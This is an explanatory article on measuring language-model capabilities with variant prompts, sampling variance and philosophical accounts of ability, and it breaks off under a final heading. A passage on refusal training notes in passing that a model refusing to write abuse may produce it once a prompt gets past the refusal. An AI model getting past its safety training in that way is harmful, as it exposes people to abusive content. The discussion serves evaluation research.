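# Measuring AI capability across families of prompt variants

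## What is a family of variants, and what is it meant to test?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. People who build, buy or regulate these models want to know what they can do. They usually express their findings as a *capability claim*, a statement that a model can do a specific kind of task under specific conditions and with a specific reliability. For example, they might claim that a model can solve at least 95% of two-step arithmetic problems written in plain English. The usual evidence for such a claim comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with an answer key.

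A model can answer a fixed item correctly because it has the capability, because it memorised the answer during training, because it guessed well, or because it followed some cue in the wording that happens to go with the right answer. A *variant family*, which is an original item together with altered versions that test the same capability, helps evaluators tell these cases apart. Some alterations should leave the answer unchanged and others should change it, and the evaluator works out in advance which is which.

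### Query, prompt and completion

A school problem might read, "A box holds 12 pens. Mia buys 3 boxes and gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" The answer is 12 × 3 − 5 = 31.

The *query* is the underlying problem, independent of its wording, such as how many pens remain after five are taken from three boxes of twelve. The *prompt* is the exact input the model receives, including punctuation and any instruction before the question, such as "Give only the number". One query can have any number of prompts. A *completion* is one answer the model produces to one prompt.

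The same prompt can yield different completions because a language model's text is produced by sampling. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software around it draws one according to those probabilities. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats a model as a probability distribution over outputs, given the input, so each completion is a single draw. If the distribution for the pens prompt puts 0.8 on answers of 31 and 0.2 on answers of 36, about one completion in five will be wrong, and nobody can tell beforehand which.

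Evaluators can try to remove the randomness by changing a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours the likeliest tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the top one. However, the models that companies serve over the internet still vary at temperature zero, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) traces most of this variation to batching. The server processes a request together with other users' requests, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the machine adds long lists of numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives slightly different sums. Some models do not offer the setting. Claude 5 Sonnet ignores it, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Even where temperature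 zero works as intended, it only hides the model's uncertainty, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. A model that puts 55 per cent on the right token and 45 per cent on a wrong one will give the right one every time, so repeated runs will not reveal how close the two were.

A benchmark score usually averages over items. The evaluator marks each item 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and reports the mean. In the notation of Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, where A(xᵢ) is model A's mark on question i out of N:

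score = (1/N) · [A(x₁) + A(x₂) + … + A(x_N)]

*New Report*, from NIST, the US government's measurement institute, notes that evaluators use this number for two different quantities. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the set, while generalized accuracy is performance across the larger population of similar questions. Sometimes only the set itself matters, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions the authorities publish in advance. But a capability claim is nearly always about the larger population.

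### The pens family

Here is a small family built on the pens item.

| Version | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A box holds 12 pens. Mia buys 3 boxes and gives away 5 pens. How many are left? | 31 |
| Paraphrase | Mia buys 3 boxes of pens, with 12 in each, and then gives 5 pens to friends. How many pens does she still have? | 31 |
| Irrelevant clause | A box holds 12 pens. Mia buys 3 boxes, 2 of them blue, and gives away 5 pens. How many are left? | 31 |
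| Renumbered | A box holds 14 pens. Mia buys 4 boxes and gives away 9 pens. How many are left? | 47 |
| Unanswerable | A box holds 12 pens. Mia buys 3 boxes and gives away some pens. How many are left? | No number; the prompt does not give enough information |

A *paraphrase* changes the wording but keeps the query and its answer. The version with an irrelevant clause adds the colour of two boxes, which doesn't affect the count.

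The renumbered version is one kind of *counterfactual variant*, an item with some detail changed and the correct answer worked out again. A *renumbered variant* changes names or quantities but keeps the method of solution, so 14 × 4 − 9 gives 47 by the same two steps. A *changed-rule variant* alters a convention that the task normally relies on, such as the number base. The pens item is a poor candidate for a change to base eight. There, 12 means ten, so three boxes hold thirty pens, and the twenty-five that remain are written 31, the same as the original answer. Evaluators therefore need to work out the new answer to check whether it differs from the original.

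In the unanswerable version, the right response is to point out the gap. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) builds 4,473 tests from 100 school maths problems. Six kinds of variant keep the answer: paraphrase, typing errors, altered formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding, and added instructions that conflict with the task. A seventh makes the question unanswerable, either by leaving out information or by introducing an impossible premise. A model that notices Mia's missing figure may still miss the second kind of problem. The four models tested, all fairly old by 2026, correctly declined to answer questions with missing information 92 to 95 per cent of the time. When the question rested on an impossible premise, three of them declined only 7 or 8 per cent of the time, and otherwise mostly carried the arithmetic through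 and returned a number.

### Answers that should stay and answers that should move

A family can test *invariance*, which means the answer stays the same when it should, as with the paraphrase and the remark about blue boxes. It can also test *sensitivity*, which means the answer changes correctly when it should. The answer should change to 47 in the renumbered version, and the model should give no number when the figure is missing.

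A model that outputs 31 whatever the input would get the original problem right. It would also be right when the problem is paraphrased or the colour of the boxes changes, so it would score perfectly on invariance. But it would still answer 31 to the renumbered problem, where 47 is correct, and to the problem that has no answer. An evaluator who had written only paraphrases, even five hundred of them, would have missed both errors. The example is relevant in practice because a model that had memorised this one item would produce much the same results.

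A model can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose it multiplies the first two numbers in the prompt and subtracts the third. It gets 31 on the original and 47 on the renumbered version, so its answer changes when it should. On the version with the blue boxes, it computes 12 × 3 − 2 and wrongly answers 34. It still answers the paraphrase in the table correctly, because the numbers there come in the order 3, 12, 5. But given the paraphrase "Mia gives away 5 pens from her 3 boxes of 12", it would compute 5 × 3 − 12 and answer 3. So the two kinds of test catch different faults, and how much a paraphrase can catch depends on what it rearranges. Even passing every test wouldn't show whether a model is doing the arithmetic or something else that gives the same answers on these few prompts.

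### Variation between completions and variation between prompts

Results can differ because sampling may produce different completions of the same prompt, and because different prompts may have different chances of success.

Running one prompt many times improves the estimate of a model's accuracy on that prompt only. Suppose a model answers the original pens prompt correctly with probability 0.95 and the paraphrase with probability 0.60. An evaluator who runs the original a thousand times will get an estimate very close to 0.95, but will learn nothing about the model's accuracy on the paraphrase without running it too.

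Messing puts this into a formula for the variance of a benchmark score, meaning how widely the score would scatter if one ran the evaluation again with fresh items, wordings and completions. Without its terms for temperature, for the choice of model and for residual error, it comes to

variance = σ²(items)/N + σ²(wordings)/V + σ²(items × wordings)/(N·V) + σ²(repeats)/(N·V·R)

where N is the number of items, V the number of wordings and R the number of completions for each combination. The "items × wordings" term covers wordings that suit some items and not others. R appears only under the variance that comes from repeats. With a single wording, V is 1, and an evaluator can raise R as far as the budget allows without reducing the wording term at all. Wang makes a parallel point about the choice of questions: rerunning a fixed set shows how much the model's answers vary, but not how the score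 would have changed with another, equally good set.

If an evaluator takes only one completion per prompt, and the model gets the original right and the paraphrase wrong, the difference may be due to the wording or to chance. Haase and colleagues separated the two by collecting 100 completions from each of 12 models for each of 10 prompts, all of which asked for uses of a plastic bottle. The prompt accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in the originality of the ideas, and repeated sampling for 11 per cent. For the number of ideas, the figures were 4 and 34 per cent. The 36 per cent doesn't isolate the effect of rewording, since five of the ten prompts added something of substance, such as a worked example or a creative persona, and only four made minor edits. Messing found a much smaller effect on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, where accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across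 four prompt variants. An evaluator can't assume that either result holds for a new task, and needs several completions of each of several prompts to measure the effect there.

### Where the method comes from

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two words such as "bat" and "pat" that differ in one sound and in meaning, to show that a language treats the difference between those sounds as significant. Software engineers use a similar method, the metamorphic test, which alters a program's input and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. In 2020 two groups applied these ideas systematically to language models, most of which then did one narrow job, such as labelling a review positive or negative.

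*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing models. Ribeiro and colleagues objected to the standard practice of scoring a model on examples held back from the same collection as its training data, because those examples share the training data's biases and a single accuracy figure does not show where the model fails. In CheckList, test makers fill in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or names, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple cases with known answers. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, and a directional expectation test changes it in a way that should shift the output in a known direction. Test makers can turn one idea into hundreds of cases by using templates with slots for interchangeable words.

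The tests found faults in products already on sale. Google's sentiment model changed its verdict on 20.8 per cent of airline tweets when the testers swapped one place name for another. When they added a plainly negative sentence such as "You are lame", its output became noticeably more positive 34.6 per cent of the time. In a two-hour trial with 18 practitioners who were new to the task, those who had the list of capabilities and the templates found about six significant bugs each, compared with about two for those who had neither.

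An invariance test of this form compares the model's outputs with one another, so it needs no answer key and is easy to run on unlabelled text. For the same reason, a model that always gives the same output passes every time, even if that output is wrong, and only the other two columns can reveal this problem.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) emphasize sensitivity, meaning whether a model's answer changes when the right answer does. They worried that systematic gaps in datasets let a crude rule score well. In DROP, a reading test that involves counting and arithmetic, the most common answer to "How many…?" was 2. They asked dataset creators to make small edits by hand to items from their own test sets, usually changing the right answer. In "two similarly-colored dogs", for example, "two" might become "three", or "dogs"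 might become "cats". The small edit keeps whatever cue the original contained, so a model that relies on the cue now gets the item wrong. The creators were to make the edits without seeing any model's output, so that the edits wouldn't be skewed towards that model's quirks.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, and the models they tested did worse on all ten than on the original test items. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8 to 84.2 per cent. On DROP the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and the model answered every question in a set correctly, including the original, only 39 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, and their own scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points, which suggests that the models did not do worse simply because the edited items were harder. DROP was not among the four, and some of its edits added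 steps of reasoning. But the model did better on those than on the edits that reordered events, so the extra steps cannot account for the whole decline. Gardner and colleagues wrote that a contrast set has "only negative predictive power". It can show that a model goes wrong near an item, but it cannot confirm that the model has the matter right, because nobody can write out every nearby input.

Recent suites draw on both traditions and add repeated sampling. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of elementary tasks, has 136 families of four prompts each. The variants in a family rename things, reorder clauses or change the layout. They test the same skill at the same difficulty, but their correct answers may differ. The evaluators collect six completions per prompt, so they can score consistency across repeated completions separately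 from consistency across variants.

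## Why is one correct answer weak evidence of a capability?

A capability claim covers problems that the evaluator never posed, so a model's correct answer of 31 to the pens problem is weak evidence for such a claim. This is so even if any success proves an ability, as one philosophical view has it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) ask what must be true for a model to have a capability. The two philosophers base their answer on an old debate about what it means for a person to be able to do something.

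### The naive protocol

They reject a procedure that judges a capability from a single answer. In this procedure, the evaluator decides what counts as success at the task, writes one query and then fixes the background conditions. For a language model, these conditions include the method of turning the query into a prompt, the sampling settings and any software surrounding the model. The evaluator concludes that the model has the capability if its one answer is right, and that it lacks the capability if the answer is wrong.

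Harding and Sharadin's human example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The naive protocol is to show him one vase in one room. If the vase is a forgery and he says so, he passes, but someone tossing a coin would pass half the time. They conclude that an account of capability must require reliable success, distinguish competence from performance, and exclude success by coincidence.

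### Reliability

A hypothetical program called UNIFORM shows why luck matters. It ignores its input and picks each token at random from its vocabulary, with equal probability. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, UNIFORM will begin its reply to "What is 23 + 34?" with 57 about once in 100,000 runs. Given enough runs, it would produce any answer that any model has given. An evaluator who saw only a run that began with 57 would have to conclude that UNIFORM can add.

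So a success should count for more when the model succeeds reliably across a range of suitable queries. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the model's probability of getting it right reaches a threshold δ, which separates stable capability from "lucky guesses". This rules out UNIFORM, but the threshold applies to one task at a time. A model that has memorised the answer to a single item reaches any δ on that item, which is why Harding and Sharadin ask for success on many queries and not just on many completions.

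Inferring that a model lacks a capability from one wrong answer, as the naive protocol does, is just as hasty. The model may have missed the item because of an unlucky sample, ambiguous wording or an error in the scoring software. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore calls a single failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis", and defines capability as a consistent pattern over groups of items with similar conditions.

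### Competence and performance

If Kevin can spot forgeries but the room is dark or he is distracted, he will make mistakes even though he still has the ability. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, call the underlying ability "competence" and its use on a given occasion "performance". The distinction is hard to ignore with language models, because a few worked examples in the prompt, or an instruction to reason step by step, can raise a model's score considerably without changing the model.

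*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) gives a recent example with small open models. One of its tests, SimpleToM, asks several questions about the same scenario, including what a character's mental state is and what the character will do. Llama-3.1-8B identified the mental state 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted the behaviour only 28.9 per cent of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent, and the much lower score suggests that something biased the model towards the wrong answer. When the prompt included a reminder about the mental state, the behaviour score rose to 63.2 per cent.

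An evaluator who had used only the plain prompt would have underrated the model. But Saxena and colleagues caution that such a recovery does not establish that the model already had all the knowledge it needed, and a reminder may do part of the task itself. A score of 63.2 is also not far above chance.

The obvious remedy is to let the background conditions vary. Harding and Sharadin call the result the orthodox analysis, and they think most people who work on machine learning hold it without saying so:

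*A model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across queries for that task.*

On the orthodox analysis, one good prompt is enough. Kevin's failures in the dark no longer count against him, because he would succeed in a well-lit room. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition. It averages performance over a distribution of queries and prompts, and counts a capability as present if the average stays well above a baseline even when the queries and prompts change slightly. Suppose a model scores 95 per cent with one prompt in twenty and zero with the rest. It has the capability on the orthodox analysis, but its average is under 5 per cent, so on the stricter definition the capability is at most latent, meaning that prompting can bring it out.

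### Coincidence

A model can succeed for the wrong reason even when it is reliable and the prompt can be chosen freely. Kevin might label every vase correctly because he has seen them all before and remembers their labels. Or he might be sorting the worn vases from the pristine ones, in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. He would be reliable in both cases, but his success would not show that he can detect forgeries.

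Harding and Sharadin give two example prompts. One is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The other is an instruction to output a random number between 50 and 60, followed by the same question. If the model replies 57 to either prompt, it is correct, but it has not added the numbers.

These prompts expose a serious fault in the orthodox analysis, even though they look like tricks. A prompting strategy can be any procedure that turns a query into an input, so an evaluator could work out each sum first and write the answer into the prompt. The model would then reliably give correct sums under some set of background conditions, so on this analysis any model that can copy a number would count as able to add.

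The same problem occurs in real evaluations. Harding and Sharadin cite tests of whether BERT, an early language model, could tell if one sentence follows from others. Much of its high score came from three crude rules, one of which was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It scored lower on items designed so that these rules gave the wrong answer. They also cite a finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset for testing causal reasoning.

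*BrainBench* (2026) describes a more recent case. Walking is usually the sensible choice when a destination is close by, so a model that follows this pattern will usually be right. It will be wrong when the destination is a car wash, because the car has to come too. Models averaged 40 per cent on questions with a hidden physical constraint of this sort. *BrainBench* attributes the errors to models failing to use knowledge they have, which would make them failures of performance. Whatever the cause, a model's correct answers to ordinary questions about nearby shops were weak evidence that it was considering the purpose of the trip.

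### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin repair the orthodox analysis by adding the condition that the model tries to do the task. In their version, a model has a capability if there is some set of background conditions in which, reliably across queries, it succeeds at the task if it tries. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, traces the modern form of this idea to G. E. Moore, who proposed in 1912 that a person can do something if they would do it if they chose to. Later philosophers replaced "chose" with "tried", partly because people do many things without choosing beforehand.

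A language model may not be the sort of thing that tries. Harding and Sharadin give the word a thin technical sense that does not depend on the answer: a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. A good explanation lets one predict what would have happened had things been different, so they propose a behavioural test. An output counts as an attempt at the task if

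1. it changes when the evaluator alters the input in a way that matters to the task, and
2. it stays the same when the evaluator alters the input in a way that does not.

These are the sensitivity and invariance of a variant family, but here they help the evaluator decide whether an answer is evidence about the capability at all.

Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. It may have added the numbers, or it may have followed an instruction to output 57. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by changing the question. If the model is adding, it will reply 58 when 23 is changed to 24, and it will still reply 57 when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If it is following the instruction, it will reply 57 even when 23 is changed to 24. The evaluator can also replace the 57 in the instruction with another number and see whether the reply changes to match.

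If the model is following an order to give a random number, its reply should fail the second part of the test, because replacing the plus sign with "plus" will probably change the number. But if the model picks evenly among the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60, it will repeat 57 about one time in eleven, and the evaluator will see no change. The test therefore needs repeated completions for the same reason the original question did.

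A model can attempt a task and fail. For example, it might answer 27 + 34 with 51 because it adds each column and drops the carry. If it also answers 28 + 34 with 52, and still answers 51 when the evaluator rewords the original sum, its output passes the behavioural test and counts as a failed attempt at addition. A failed attempt is evidence against the capability, but a refusal or a reply about the history of arithmetic is not.

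### The protocol

The resulting procedure replaces the naive one. The evaluator

1. decides what counts as success and writes many queries;
2. chooses several sets of background conditions and runs every query under each of them;
3. applies a test for attempts, fixed in advance, to every output, and discards the outputs that fail it;
4. checks whether there is any set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the outputs that remain.

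One way to test for a capability is to discard the trials in which the model did not attempt the task and judge it on the rest. This removes undeserved successes, such as answering 57 only because the prompt said to, and failures that are not evidence about the capability. Suppose a model is given 100 sums, refuses 40 and gets 57 of the other 60 right. Its raw score is 57 per cent, but it succeeds on 95 per cent of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn that the conclusion weakens as more trials are discarded. If the model had attempted only three sums and got them all right, its perfect score would be very weak evidence of the capability.

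Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Harding and Sharadin argue that such training mostly changes how often a model tries. A model that refuses to write abuse may write it fluently once someone finds a prompt that gets past the refusal. They similarly distinguish worked examples, which help get the model to attempt the intended task, from step-by-step reasoning, which raises its chance of success when it does. Since different models respond to different prompts, they think a fair comparison should test each model under the conditions that suit it best.

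That last recommendation again allows good scores to arise by chance, because an evaluator who tries enough prompts will find one that looks good. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options, and the evaluator tries 200 prompts on ten questions each, with fresh guesses every time. At least one prompt has about an even chance of yielding seven or more right answers. Discarding non-attempts would not reliably prevent this, because some lucky guesses will also pass a short behavioural test. The evaluator should rerun the winning prompt on questions that were not used to choose it.

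The account also allows narrower claims about capability. If an auction house only ever shows Kevin vases he has already seen, he can do the job there, although he lacks the general ability. Similarly, a model that has memorised every question it will be asked in use has a capability specific to that setting.

### Where the account runs out

Harding and Sharadin admit that their behavioural test does not suit every task. For some tasks, such as translation, any change to the input may matter, so the evaluator has no harmless change to use in the second part of the test. It can also be hard to judge whether a change is large enough. They give the example of a question that the model may have memorised, where it is unclear how much the evaluator must reword it to get beyond the memorised text.

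Behavioural tests cannot distinguish between two capabilities that produce the same outputs in all conditions, even if one involves understanding a text and the other only sensitivity to which words tend to occur together. Harding and Sharadin suggest that evaluators may then have to examine the representations and computations inside the model that produce the output.

The problem arises in simpler cases too. The model that drops the carry can be described as trying to add and failing, or as succeeding at adding without carrying, and the second description predicts its answers better. An evaluator who applied the second description only to the wrong answers would discard them as non-attempts at addition, keep the sums that need no carry, and report that the model adds perfectly. Deciding in advance what counts as an attempt guards against this, though it does not settle which description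 is right.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer raised the best-known objection to conditional analyses in 1968. In Kittle's retelling, Larry has a pathological aversion to red sweets. If he tried to take one from the bowl in front of him, he would succeed, since nothing would stop his hand. But his aversion makes him unable to try, so he cannot take a red sweet even though the conditional is true.

Harding and Sharadin recognize that the same could happen with a model. Safety training could be so thorough that no prompt would ever get the model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability. The protocol can't settle whether the model has the ability, because the evaluator discards non-attempts and would have nothing left to score.

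Philosophers have proposed repairs to the conditional analysis. Roderick Chisholm added the requirement that nothing already guarantees that the person will not try. Harding and Sharadin say they could adopt a later proposal by Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires that some action practically available to the agent would bring about the result if the agent tried it. For a language model, they would measure availability by the probability the model assigns to outputs that amount to the action. Kittle argues that Lehrer's objection also defeats the proposal by Mandelkern and colleagues, and opposes any revival of the conditional analysis.

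Even while this dispute continues, evaluators can report how often the model attempts the task under the stated conditions and, separately, how often its attempts succeed. Larry's case is a problem only for someone who wants to reduce the two figures to a single yes or no.

### How much a success weighs

How much a right answer should move an evaluator depends on how probable it was under each explanation. Bayes' rule puts this as

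odds after the result = odds before × P(result | capable) / P(result | rival)

Suppose the pens problem has four options, and a capable model answers correctly 95 per cent of the time while a guesser does so 25 per cent of the time. One right answer multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 0.95/0.25, or 3.8. An evaluator who began at even odds should then put the chance that the model is capable at about 79 per cent, and one who began at ten to one against should put it at only about 28 per cent. Five right answers to independent questions multiply the odds by 3.8⁵, or about 790, which would convince either evaluator.

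A wrong answer is stronger evidence here than a right one. A guesser gives a wrong answer with probability 0.75 and a capable model with probability 0.05, so a wrong answer favours guessing by 15 to 1. But this comparison leaves out the possibility that a capable model failed because of the wording. An evaluator who thinks that likely should shift less toward guessing.

The figure of 790 assumes that the successes are independent. If a model without the capability always picks option B, and B is correct, it will be right on all five completions of the same prompt. Five successes are then little better evidence of the capability than one. Paraphrases that keep the options in the same order have the same weakness.

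A model that lacks the capability may also get the right answer without guessing. The table gives illustrative probabilities of a right answer to four versions of the pens problem, under four explanations of how the model gets its answers. The last two explanations are the faulty models from the pens family: the memoriser, which always answers 31, and the crude rule, which uses the first three numbers in the order they appear.

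| Version | Capable | Guesser | Memoriser | Crude rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Irrelevant clause | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Renumbered | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Success on five paraphrases multiplies the odds of capability over the memoriser by (0.95/0.98)⁵, or about 0.86, which slightly weakens the case for capability. One success on the renumbered version multiplies those odds by 47.5, but only the version with the irrelevant clause can distinguish capability from the crude rule. Success on all three of the original, the renumbered version and the version with the irrelevant clause favours capability over each of the three rivals by about 45 to 1 or more. A family of variants is useful to the extent that it distinguishes capability from rival explanations, and adding more variants of a kind already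 included may not help.

Paraphrases can still help distinguish capability from memorisation if rewording disrupts recall. If a model that had memorised the answer got each paraphrase right only 60 per cent of the time, five correct answers would favour capability by about 10 to 1, provided each paraphrase disrupted recall independently.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, show that a test containing only false definitions can overstate what a model knows. They took definitions from an international standard and made 4,618 false versions by deleting a qualifying phrase or swapping key terms for related ones. They then asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whether each true or false definition was correct. Most of the models identified the false definitions with high accuracy, which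 on its own would have suggested expertise. But they also rejected many of the true ones, and a model that rejected everything would get every false definition right. Opus 4.6 erred in the other direction, often noting a problem with a definition but accepting it anyway.

A test is even more informative if the rival explanation predicts a particular wrong answer. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes trap tasks for which the researchers calculated in advance the wrong answer that a tempting shortcut would give. The hardest traps involved conditions outside the range in which a standard approximation holds, and models solved 42 per cent of them. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations returned exactly the predicted wrong answer. An ordinary slip could have produced almost any number,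 so an exact match is much stronger evidence for the shortcut than a wrong answer alone.

### Why a few questions may be enough for people

Schools certify people based on a few dozen exam questions, without repeating the exam with different numbers to check that they understand it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and why it may not work for models.

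Their explanation is based on how people misunderstand concepts. Somebody who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways, so an examiner can choose questions that rule out all of these common misunderstandings at once. When judging the odds that a candidate understands the concept, the examiner can ignore most rival explanations for correct answers because they don't fit any human candidate.

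Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each relevant string as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone set* S is a smallest set of questions such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

So any person who answers all the keystone questions correctly understands the concept. Let F_l be the set of interpretations that models can have. If every interpretation in F_l is also in F_h, the questions test models as well as they test people. But if models can misunderstand the concept in ways that people never do, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

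A benchmark can still be used to predict scores on similar items. A model that gets 95 per cent on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95 per cent on another sample from the same source. The keystone assumption matters when someone infers from the exam score that the model can do things the exam did not test.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones to look for potemkins. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. They then asked the models to judge whether examples were instances of each concept, produce instances under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not qualify. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme.

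In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, the models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate for that task to make 1 stand for chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got a little over 27 per cent of those questions wrong. The researchers did not double the generation and editing rates, which mean 40 per cent wrong. The conference text gives 0.44 as the overall classification rate, but its rows for the seven models average 0.55.

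A correct definition alone may be weak evidence of understanding, since a teacher would also want to see a pupil use the idea. The researchers tested this by simulation, counting a concept as understood if a model went on to answer ten further classification questions correctly. Among concepts that a model had defined correctly, the share understood was 0.19, rising to 0.40 when the researchers also required four correct classifications beforehand. This standard is demanding. A model with a 91 per cent chance of getting each question right, independently of the rest, would get all ten right only about 39 per cent of the time.

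They also tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or no stable idea at all. Models produced an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then judged their own work in a separate query. After correcting for the doubling, the judgement contradicted the original answer about 11 per cent of the time on average, about 32 per cent for GPT-4o and only one or two per cent for the reasoning model o3-mini.

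A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, disputes the premise about people. It argues that a correct definition does not guarantee understanding in humans either, because students memorise definitions and stock problems to pass exams. It also criticises the study for measuring no human baseline and for a doubling that makes the rates look worse. However, the post corrects for the doubling by halving all three columns, when the researchers had doubled only one.

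The complaint about the baseline is sound. Mancoridis and colleagues claim that people who understand a concept would not make these errors, but they support this with examples of the errors rather than human scores on the same test. Without those scores, nobody can say how much of the gap between defining a concept and using it is specific to models. Still, the post's author guesses that people would not fail 20 to 30 per cent of the time, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly. The seven models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. For those seven, at least, a correct definition was weak evidence that the model could use the concept, and human scores would not change that.

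## When is one success enough?

A golfer who has sunk a long putt was able to sink it. The philosopher J. L. Austin held that this follows from what the words mean in ordinary English. If he was right, one correct completion proves that a model can produce that answer, even if it did so by luck.

### Does doing a thing show that one can do it?

In 1976, the philosopher Anthony Kenny rejected the inference from one success to an ability. He argued that a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. Kenny also said that he could not spell "seize", even though he got it right half the time by guessing the order of the vowels. He counted each correct spelling as doing something he could not do.

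Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, argues that "can" has two readings. Maisy stands in front of a safe whose combination, unknown to her, is 448-961-5237. She can dial any number, including that one, so in a weak sense she can open the safe. In a stronger and more natural sense she can't, because she doesn't know what to dial. Leaving out some refinements, Schwarz defines the two readings like this:

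- A person can do something *effectively* if there is at least one possible situation, with the relevant facts about the person and the surroundings held fixed, in which the person does it.
- A person can do something *transparently* if there is at least one such situation in which the person does it as the result of a decision that gives good reason to expect success.

An accidental success is enough for the weak reading but not for the strong one, and which reading a speaker means depends on the claim. "Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds" normally has the weak reading. Nobody means that Bolt can run that exact time at will, so a single race proves the claim. "Cyril can recite the first ten digits of π" normally has the strong reading, so Cyril would not prove it by saying ten random digits that happened to be right.

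Even the strong reading does not require repeated success. Schwarz imagines a time traveller telling Betsy, a novice at darts, that her next throw will hit the bullseye. She can then hit it in the strong sense, although she would miss with nearly every other throw. In a later post, *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz separates two intuitions that make people want more than a lucky hit. One is that ability requires robustness, meaning success in varied circumstances, which is what tests on many prompts measure. The other is that it requires control, meaning that the person can guarantee the result.

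In *Chance, ability, and control*, Mandelkern (2024) uses probability to defend the inference from success to ability. In the paper's example, five-year-old Susie hits the bullseye with about one dart in a thousand. The natural estimate of the chance that she will be able to hit it at 3 pm is 0.1 per cent. If ability required control, that chance would have to be zero, because everyone knows that Susie has no control over where the dart lands. Mandelkern also points out that people never judge someone less likely to be able to do something than to try and succeed at it. The laws of probability require this pattern if success entails ability.

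Boylan, in *Does success entail ability?*, agrees that after a fluke it is hard to deny that the player was able to hit the bullseye on that throw. Before the throw, however, "I can hit it" is a much stronger claim. Boylan imagines a player with poor aim who always hits the board, and divides the board into a million numbered regions, so that the player is certain to hit one of them. If success entailed ability, there would be a particular region that the player can hit on this throw, which would be an incredible claim. Boylan concludes that success does not strictly entail ability, and attributes the difference between before and after the throw to the openness of the future. Mandelkern's treatment of a similar case suggests the reply that one of the million claims of the form "I can hit region *n*" is true, but each is far too improbable to assert.

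Evaluators don't need to settle this, because both philosophers are discussing specific abilities, such as hitting the bullseye on this throw. Mandelkern grants that one bullseye does not show a general ability to hit bullseyes, and says that nobody thinks it does. A capability claim is general, so a single success does not establish it on either view. But one success does show that a model can produce a result in the weak sense of "can", meaning at least sometimes, and that is enough for some purposes.

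### A counterexample that anyone can check

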